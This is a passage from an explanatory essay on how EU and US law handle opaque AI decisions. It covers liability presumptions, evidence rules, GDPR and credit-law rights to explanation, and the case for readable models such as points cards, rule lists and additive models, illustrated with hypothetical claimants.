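4. Jonas may still face excessive difficulties of proof after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. In that case the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as he shows that what it presumes is likely.

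The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

The last step matters most for opaque systems. The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and state that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that he faces excessive difficulties. The step's effect will depend largely on what national courts mean by "likely". In Germany, where a civil judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, it could help Jonas a great deal. It may add little in Ireland, where courts already ask only whether a fact is more likely than not.

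A presumption determines who should lose when nobody can establish what happened. Jonas can win even if no expert knows whether the network misread a sensor or learned the wrong response to exercise. But the manufacturer will not learn from the judgment what to repair, and it may sometimes have to pay damages even though its pump worked properly. To rebut the presumption, the manufacturer has to explain the behavior of a network it may not understand either, which gives it a financial reason to keep good records or build something simpler.

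The directive might also let manufacturers use opacity as a defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence should rarely cover a fault that testing would have revealed, since a tester can find that a pump overdoses patients after exercise without knowing why. The directive lets member states remove the defence, subject to conditions.

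Grozdanovski (2024), in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, objects that the EU's evidence rules mainly help people find out whether a defendant complied with technical standards. He argues that a fair trial also requires an explanation of how the system works and why it produced the harmful output, because otherwise neither side can argue properly about the cause. In his view, this serves defendants badly too. The disclosure duty covers any relevant evidence, not only compliance papers, but a court cannot order a manufacturer to hand over an explanation that nobody has. The explanation Grozdanovski demands is more than Jonas needs for compensation, but a manufacturer with a sound pump would need it to clear itself.

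The directive applies only to products that firms put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. If a state is late, an injured person there generally cannot rely directly on the directive against a private manufacturer, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

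A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have done more for Marta. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, and gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of what it would cover. Under certain conditions, a court would have presumed that a defendant's proven fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Marta must therefore rely on discrimination law and her country's rules on fault.

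### Legal duties without the records

All these rules depend on someone having evidence to disclose. Marta would naturally bring her claim against the employer that rejected her, but the vendor holds the model. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article by Piernot and Ana Jankov, describes this as a common problem in the EU. An AI-assisted decision often passes through several companies' models, data and software, and the organisation that must explain it often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies tend to log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often do not log the model version, its settings, the cut-off score or any later processing that shaped the result.

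This could defeat Marta's claim even if the employer has hidden nothing. Suppose she was rejected in April and the vendor updated the filter in June. Her expert can run only the June version. If it gives her a score of 66, no one can tell whether the April version treated her unfairly or whether he is testing a different model.

Even the Product Liability Directive does not fully solve this. Its disclosure duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it does not clearly reach records that only a supplier holds. The Directive also does not specify whether a manufacturer "fails to disclose" a log that it never kept. If courts decide that it does not, manufacturers could reduce their risk of liability by keeping fewer records, unless a separate logging duty applies.

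### AI output as evidence

AI output can also be used as evidence in court. A prosecutor may want to show the jury that a facial recognition program matched the defendant to a security video. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, including any AI the expert used. The rule does not clearly apply if the prosecutor instead calls an officer who, in the words of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), "merely 'pressed the button'". The committee, which drafts these rules for the federal judiciary, proposed Rule 707 to cover such cases.

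Under the proposal, a party that offers such output without an expert must meet the same four conditions. The output must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft so that the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, though courts could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

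Under the draft note to the rule, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert describes how developers trained the system and evidence such as validation studies shows that its error rate is low. The tests must also resemble the case, because a program that does well on passport photographs may do badly on a dark video. Under the note, judges should also ask whether the training data represent the relevant population.

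The rule is far from becoming law. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records objections that it could cover routine material such as location data, and that expert fees would favour rich litigants. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 was already enough, while the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that unexamined AI evidence is a problem now, especially in criminal cases. The committee decided to consult technology experts in the autumn and not to republish its revised draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start date more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

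*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) presents an alternative by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. The hearsay rule generally bars a witness from repeating what another person told her as proof that it is true. Bellin would extend that rule, with its exceptions, to witnesses who repeat an AI system's output. The committee thought the rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That objection is not decisive, since courts already admit some hearsay from people who have died.

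Criminal defendants have also fought for access to the software used against them. TrueAllele is a commercial program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered its maker to let the defence examine the source code under a protective order, noting that reviewers had found errors in other DNA programs. By contrast, in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court relied partly on validation studies to uphold a murder conviction, although the defence had never seen TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey approach is safer for the accused, because a study of average performance can miss a coding error that appears only with unusual samples.

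However, access to source code helps only when the code contains the method. Programmers wrote TrueAllele's instructions, so an expert can compare them with the statistics they are supposed to carry out. A facial recognition network's code is as uninformative as the code at Ana's bank, so the defence would need to run the network on other faces filmed in similar light and count its mistakes. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules allows for such testing in its draft note by asking judges to consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system, for instance through research licences.

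## What the law says a person must be told

Marta and Jonas are seeking compensation, so a court can order the other side to produce evidence. Ana has only a letter refusing her a loan. She needs to know what the bank based its refusal on before she can decide whether to complain. How much the bank must tell her depends on which law she relies on.

A person in the EU would probably look first to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must let the person give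 their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Article 15(1)(h) also gives Ana the right to ask the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use her data, whether it makes such decisions about her. If it does, she may obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for her.

### The dispute over a right to an explanation

Recital 71 says that a person should be able to obtain an explanation after an automated decision, but neither article contains the word "explanation". Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own.

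In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of an individual decision. Legislators had left that right out of the binding articles, and the three scholars took "logic involved" to mean how a system works in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it. They argued that because Article 22 lets people contest a decision, people must be told enough about it to do so. Under the first reading, Ana's bank could tell every applicant only that it scores income, debt and missed payments, while under the second it would have to tell Ana what counted against her application.

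### Who has to answer

Before the Court of Justice of the European Union settled that question, it had to decide who owes the information. It did so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, which concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which items it had used or how much each one counted. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

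If that argument had succeeded, the woman could not have found out how her score was calculated. The agency knew but would have had no duty to tell her, and a lender with such a duty generally does not have the information. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was too low.

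The ruling stops companies from avoiding Article 22 by dividing the work between them. It does not clearly cover a bank whose loan officers often overrule the score. An applicant cannot know how often they do, so Ana may have to argue with the bank before she knows whether the GDPR gives her this right. On the facts so far, she has a good case, because her bank refuses everyone who scores below 0.

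### What the answer must contain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, settled most of the dispute about explanations. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, the opposite of what the phone company had been told.

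In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had complied, although the company had sent CK nothing more, so she went back to court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said that she should receive her data, the formula, the value she had been given for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also said that she should receive a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

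The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The Court cited recital 71 but relied mainly on the purpose of the right, since people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument.

The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

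Ana's bank therefore could not simply send her its mathematical formula. It would have to explain in words that it used her income, debt and missed payments, and how these led to the refusal. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it enough for the company to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and a company can produce one by rerunning the model with altered inputs, as Marta's expert did.

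A bank can follow this suggestion even if its system is opaque. An employee at Ana's bank can enter one missed payment instead of two and see whether the refusal becomes an approval, without being able to read the neural network. If courts accept that as an explanation, the GDPR does not prohibit models that nobody can follow. But the Court said only that a national judge "could" accept it, and a judge might decide that changing one input reveals too little about the "principles actually applied".

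The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify that an explanation is true. The Court of Justice replied that she can check her personal data under another part of Article 15, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the result it gave her and the real one. It did not say she must receive enough material to test the explanation herself. The contradiction in CK's case was obvious, but Ana might never notice that a plausible explanation was false.

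### Trade secrets

Both credit agencies had relied on trade secrecy. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied people access to their data when that access would reveal a business secret.

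The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the rule decides every case in advance. A company that claims secrecy, or says an answer would reveal other people's data, must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also repeated, from recital 63, that the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information at all.

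This would help Ana more than the Houston judge's approach, because at least someone independent would see the formula. The two halves of the judgment are also compatible, because a short, plain explanation seldom reveals much that a competitor could use. For example, a bank can tell Ana she needed one fewer missed payment without revealing its weights.

The procedure is slow, however, so few people would pursue it over a €10 phone contract. The Luxembourg judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and it left the Vienna court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to send her.

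### Two newer rights in the EU

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers a longer list of decisions. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the article's current text.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
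|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must answer | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system |
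| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The credit directive's main advantage for Ana is that it applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer looks at her score, reads her file and then refuses her, the bank could argue that the decision was not solely automated, so she has no right under Article 15(1)(h). The directive would still entitle her to an explanation. She could also ask the bank to review both the assessment and the decision, though a review would not entitle her to the loan. She could put her own view to the bank as well, and if the second payment was not late,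 she could say so then.

Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It requires something slightly different, because the "main elements of the decision" can include factors that never went into the model. If the loan officer was also worried about Ana's short time in her job, the bank would have to mention that. The bank might have to say less about the model itself, since the article refers to the system's role but not its logic.

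But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already covers much of the same ground. That is probably true for Ana, who also has the credit directive. Marta has more to gain from Article 86, because recruitment is on the AI Act's list and jobs have no equivalent of the credit directive. The GDPR right may not apply to her either, if a recruiter reads her score of 52 along with the rest of her application before rejecting her.

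### When Article 86 takes effect

The EU had planned to apply most rules on high-risk AI from August 2026, but the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as Jonas's insulin pump. The same dates apply to the Act's separate duties on design and documentation.

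Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave consumers before the Omnibus. The Omnibus did not postpone it, because it defers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

In practice, Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those deferred. Even if the list in Annex III, to which Article 86 refers directly, is enough to identify these systems without the classification rules, the amended Article 111(2) still prevents Article 86 from applying to them. For high-risk systems on the market or in use before the new date, 2 December 2027, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, only if the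 design changes significantly from that date onwards. Until then, every listed system in use belongs to this group, and none can have met that condition. No provision expressly suspends Article 86, but together these provisions mean that neither Ana nor Marta can use it before 2 December 2027.

A bank that keeps an older model without significantly changing its design stays outside Article 86 indefinitely, whereas systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the Omnibus's recitals, the date that counts is when that type and model was first sold. A bank could therefore buy a scoring system in 2029 and not have to explain its decisions under Article 86, as long as the vendor first sold that model before December 2027 and has not significantly redesigned it. Banks often retrain their models on new data, so whether they stay exempt will often depend on whether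 courts treat retraining as a significant change.

### Refusal notices in the United States

If Ana applied to an American bank, she would have the same rights whether or not it used AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally require a lender that refuses her credit to give her an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving her complete application. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Under Regulation B, the reasons must be the principal ones, and it is not enough to say that she failed to reach the required score.

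The official commentary on the regulation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. One method the commentary describes for choosing them is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, and pick the factors on which she did worst. Suppose that these people on average earn €25,000, owe €25,000 and have missed one payment, which gives them a score of 0 under the bank's formula. Compared with them, Ana gains 0.4 on income and 0.3 on debt but loses 1.0 on missed payments. The notice would give one reason, perhaps in the words of the regulation's sample form: "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others".

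Her debt would not appear, although it lowered her score by 1.2, because she owes less than the people who barely passed. What she is told therefore depends partly on the comparison group. If the bank had relied on a report from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would also entitle her to the agency's name, a free copy of the report, the credit score the bank used, and the main factors that lowered that score.

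The neural network makes this harder because its score is not a sum of separate points for each item. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for Regulation B, said that a lender may not use a complex model if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that methods that approximate a model after training may be hard to validate when the model is not very interpretable. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB said that lenders may not tick the closest reason on the sample form if it does not reflect the real one.

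The CFPB has since changed its policy in other areas. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and in November it proposed to narrow Regulation B's rules on discrimination, but the proposal did not concern refusal notices. Circulars only interpret the law. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and neither makes an exception for models that are hard to explain.

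American law is thus stricter than the GDPR in one respect, because Ana gets her reasons, or an offer of them, without having to know that she can ask, but she learns less about how the model works. In their 2018 article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Solon Barocas described the American notices as explanations of outcomes and the GDPR's requirement as one about logic.

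### Lawful answers that say little

A lender can comply with these rules and still give Ana little useful information. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a notice need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that Ana had lived at her address for too short a time. It can give the same reason to someone who narrowly missed the threshold and to someone who fell far short of it.

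A European bank that follows the Court's suggestion about varying the data can also choose which variations to report and how many, because the Court did not specify either. Under the formula, Ana would have reached 0 if she had earned €3,750 more or owed €5,000 less, and one fewer missed payment would have taken her above 0. If the bank gives her only the first of these true statements, she learns that a small rise in income would have been enough, but not that she lost 2.0 points for missed payments. She would then have no reason to check whether the bank had recorded those payments correctly.

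BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, is concerned that the AI Act leaves similar gaps. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls the right to an explanation the minimum people need to detect mistakes, identify unfair practices and seek redress. BEUC asks the EU for clear guidelines on what Article 86 means and how it fits with other laws. It also wants the guidelines to connect the right to an explanation with the right to complain to a regulator, and to encourage companies to explain decisions without being asked.

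The last request addresses a weakness in the Act. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of listed duties, but Article 86 is not among them. Each member state decides what penalty, if any, applies to a breach of that article. By contrast, a company that ignores a request under Article 15 of the GDPR risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

A short answer can still help Ana spot an error. If she has never missed a payment, a notice that mentions missed payments is enough to show that something is wrong. But if the record is correct and she wants to argue that two late payments should not outweigh a steady income, she needs to know the weights, and none of these laws clearly entitles her to them.

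## Choosing a model that people can read

If Ana's bank used a model short enough to print on the back of her refusal letter, it could give her the weights even without a legal duty to do so. The strongest form of pre-design transparency is to build only models whose actual calculation people can follow, because then nobody needs a separate method to find out what the system did.

### Cards, rules and curves

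Doctors and parole officials have long used points cards, which add up a few whole numbers. Ana's formula becomes one if the bank multiplies it by ten and counts money in steps of €5,000:

| Item | Points | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | +5 | +5 |
| Each full €5,000 of yearly income | +4 | +24 |
| Each full €5,000 of debt | −3 | −12 |
| Each missed payment | −10 | −20 |
| Total | | −3 |

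The bank refuses anyone whose total is below 0. Ana can check the sum by hand, and she can see that she would have scored 7 points and received the loan if the bank had recorded one missed payment instead of two. The card can also list the chance of repayment for each total, such as 27% at −10 points, 50% at 0 and 73% at 10.

The card does not match the formula perfectly. Someone with Ana's debt and missed payments who earns €34,000 scores 0.02 under the formula and passes. The card ignores the last €4,000 of income, so the bank refuses the applicant. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that rounding off a finished formula tends to make it less accurate. She prefers programs that search for the best whole-number points from the start.

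A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that fits decides the case. Rudin prints one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
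- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it by searching for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the accuracy that the developer will give up to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

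A generalised additive model is more flexible. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting value, x₁ might be income, and f₁ is the curve that turns income into a contribution to the score. Ana's formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Suppose the bank's data show that a first missed payment is a much stronger warning than a second. The curve might then subtract 1.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so Ana would score 0.1 and get her loan. The bank can print each curve as a graph, and Ana can read from it how much that factor added to or subtracted from her score.

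This clarity requires each feature to act on the score independently. The model cannot give missed payments less weight for people with high incomes unless its developer adds a term that combines missed payments and income. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models lose performance where such combinations dominate the data.

### Rudin's argument

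Rudin wants institutions to use models like these for high-stakes decisions, instead of opaque models with explanations attached. She argues that if an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, the institution could use the explanation and discard the original. A simpler imitation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the bank's network 90% of the time, then for one applicant in ten it gives reasons for the opposite decision, and applicants cannot tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

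This is a strong objection to imitations, but it does not apply to every explanation. Rerunning the network with altered inputs shows something true about it, though only a small part of what it does.

Rudin also notes that judges often have to combine a model's score with things they know that are not in the database. COMPAS, the risk tool in Loomis's case, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, she says, and many judges may not know this. With a card, they would see that the item was missing. She adds that complicated models make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

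The three rules above were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin adds that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. She thinks companies have little reason to offer open, simple models, because they can't charge much for three rules.

She therefore suggests two possible laws. One would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. The other, weaker law would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker law looks more workable. Under the ban, a court would have to decide how small a difference counts as "equally well". Under the reporting duty, regulators would have the figures and could judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of readability.

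### Why a simple model often exists

Both proposals would achieve little if accurate readable models were rare. Rudin expects to find such models because of model multiplicity, which means that many models fit the data equally well but can disagree about one person. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. The bank's formula and its card, for example, agree about nearly everyone but disagree about the man who earns €34,000.

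Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Outcomes such as loan default are noisy. Two borrowers with identical records can end up differently because one of them loses his job.
2. A very complex model fits the accidents of past cases and then does worse on new ones, so developers have to simplify it.
3. Among the simpler models that remain, many perform about equally well.
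4. Most complex models have a simple one close to them that gives nearly the same answers. If good models fill a large region, that region probably contains simple ones.

By this argument, a simple, accurate model is likely but not guaranteed. The argument is weaker where outcomes follow exactly from a complicated rule, as a finished network's outputs do. Those outputs contain no noise, so a readable model that imitates the network has to copy every detail of the rule. It therefore usually loses accuracy, even when a readable model trained on the real outcomes would not.

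Rudin and colleagues tested the idea on loan data with 23 features. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, had released the data for a competition on explaining opaque models. The results include random forests and boosted trees, which each combine many decision trees.

| Model | Accuracy | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | No |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | No |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | No |
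| Single decision tree with seven end points | about 72% | Yes |
| Additive model with 11 features | 72.4% | Yes |
| Logistic regression, a formula like Ana's | 73.1% | Yes |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | Yes |

Most of these figures varied by about two percentage points between rounds of testing, so the models' ranking means little. Opaque models had no visible advantage here, and every model was wrong about more than a quarter of borrowers. The models also relied on different facts. Boosted trees depended most on an outside risk estimate. Logistic regression depended most on how much of their available credit borrowers had used, which barely mattered to the two-layer model.

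Multiplicity also means that an institution chose its model from many. One of the group's programs lists every good small decision tree for a dataset. For data on defendants scored by COMPAS, a published display shows the best 1,365. A court that uses one of these trees has no accuracy-based reason to prefer it to a similar tree that treats some defendants better, so a defendant may have grounds to ask a judge to reverse the decision.

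### The cost in accuracy

Many people assume that more readable models are less accurate. DARPA illustrated this assumption with a curve when it launched its explainable AI programme, but Rudin points out that the curve was not based on data and had no units on its axes. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Canada's Vector Institute, still includes such a curve, although it advises developers to prefer readable models whenever performance allows.

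*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 tables of data and found "no strict trade-off" after 68,500 runs. Readable models could still be somewhat less accurate, and a larger comparison found that they were. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 tables and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. The best model, a neural network, scored 1569, a readable additive model 1292 and a linear formula 919. These ratings imply that the network should beat the additive model on about 83% of tables, and that the additive model should beat the linear formula on about 90%. So a bank that replaced Ana's straight lines with curves could expect a more accurate model that it could still print.

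Ratings measure how often a model wins, but not by how much. On average, the best method for each table had 14% less error than the additive model. For a yes-or-no prediction, Erickson and colleagues measure error by how often a model ranks a bad case above a good one. If the additive model did that in 20% of pairs, a 14% reduction would lower the figure to about 17%. That difference could matter to a bank with 100,000 applicants and to the reliable borrowers whom a less accurate model would turn away.

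Opaque models have since moved further ahead. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a neural network with 220 million weights, trained in advance on artificial tables. A user gives it past cases, and it predicts new ones without further training. One version ranks first of 89 methods on the TabArena benchmark. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) suggests how large such leads are. On 49 datasets, a TabPFN model averaged 0.854, where 1 is perfect, against 0.828 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost.

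These results count against Rudin's (2025) claim, in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, that complex neural networks have not "made a dent" on many noisy problems because they cannot. The claim is now too strong for tables in general, but it may still hold for loans and reoffending. TabArena includes tables on concrete strength and aircraft wing noise, where physics largely determines the outcome, so an average over all its tables is weak evidence about borrowers. The benchmark also splits its data at random, whereas a bank has to use data on last year's applicants to predict outcomes for next year's. Prior Labs found that conventional neural networks still performed best overall on data split by time, though these networks are opaque too.

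Comparing models on a fixed dataset also leaves out one benefit of readability, which is that people can find and correct mistakes in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Engineers who could read the models noticed mistakes in the data, and correcting them helped more than changing the algorithm.

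Readable models do take more work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, they found that no method was reliably best and that methods that search for very short models took much longer to train. Ana's bank would have to try several methods before concluding that none was good enough.

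### Images, text and readable neural networks

The case for simple models is much weaker for images and free text. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little noise to stop complex models from outperforming simple ones. The data also consist of pixels or words, with no ready-made features like income to put on a card. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate here. She and her colleagues would allow exceptions to their rule where there is no practical way to build a readable model.

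Researchers have tried to make the networks themselves more readable. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts, then calculates its answer from these alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used one to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. The network estimated things a radiologist would record, such as bone spurs, and a doctor who disagreed with an estimate could correct it and see the grade change. It graded the X-rays as accurately as an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, concept bottleneck models were between 76% and 80% accurate, depending on how they were trained, compared with about 82% for an ordinary network.

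A filter like this could help Marta, whose application the hiring network rejected. It might extract her qualifications, years of experience and career gaps from her CV, then assign each one points on a scorecard. She could see whether a career gap had lowered her score and correct a wrong date. But the step from CV to concepts would still be opaque, and researchers later found that concept scores can contain information beyond what their labels describe.

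For data in tables, *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network that breaks its internal signals into parts that people can describe. The network beat simpler readable models on nearly all the datasets tested and performed as well as XGBoost or slightly worse. On one dataset it did no better than logistic regression. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents another approach, which bases predictions on similar past cases. Lawyers will find this approach familiar, but they would want to know why the model treats two cases as similar.

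Readable language models are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI described small models they had trained with nearly all the weights set to zero. They could trace the few connections a model used for a simple task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark. They estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Guide Labs took a different approach with Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, which passes its predictions through a layer of concepts. The company says it has about 90% of the ability of existing models. Neither approach has produced a language model whose full reasoning a court could read, and most research instead analyses ordinary models after training.

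### Which branches of law need readable models

Readable models matter more in some legal settings than in others. Porębski, in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, sorts systems into readable models, opaque models with adequate explanations, and opaque models without them. He would bar opaque models without adequate explanations from all courts, because parties and higher courts need at least the declared grounds of a decision. In civil cases he would allow opaque models with adequate explanations, since these cases usually concern money and the parties value speed. In criminal cases he would allow only readable models.

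He gives two reasons for the stricter rule. Criminal procedure protects the accused against the far greater power of the state, and an approximate explanation makes her position less certain. Courts must also resolve any remaining doubt in her favour, so doubts about how a tool works could in theory lead to an acquittal.

The second reason applies to evidence of guilt, but courts have mostly used risk scores for bail, sentencing and parole, where that standard of proof usually does not apply. The first reason covers those decisions too, and it extends beyond criminal law, because governments detain migrants and remove children from their parents under other branches of law. Whether a model must be readable should therefore depend more on what the person could lose than on which kind of court hears the case.

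The type of data matters too. The recidivism results suggest that criminal courts would lose little accuracy by using a readable model, so they have few grounds for refusing one. Lending is similar, and a points card would also make it easy for an American bank to list the specific reasons the law requires. The stakes are high in Marta's case, but her CV is free text, so a rule that allowed only readable models might force employers to ignore much of what applicants write. For Jonas's insulin pump, thorough testing probably protects patients better than a readable formula that doses them less accurately.

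### Readable and still unjust

Rudin mentions the Burgess model, a 1928 parole card that added risk points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone could follow the sum, but the card was still unjust. Her own three-rule list treats young men differently from young women, and it predicts arrests, which depend both on where the police patrol and on who commits crimes. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a readable model for uses such as credit screening, warns that the rules it learns "may reflect bias, measurement artifacts, or sampling patterns".

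Critics can at least challenge a rule they can see, whereas a network might penalise immigrants through a combination of postcode and job history that nobody notices. Bad data are harder to spot than a bad rule. Ana can tell that a missed payment on her card belongs to another customer only because she knows her own history, and she doesn't know the past cases used to set the points.

A model of a readable type may still be too large to follow, like the rule sets with millions of paths. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of public-policy problems that found no trade-off between readability and accuracy, but also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain. A bank that claims its model is readable should therefore test whether applicants can use it.

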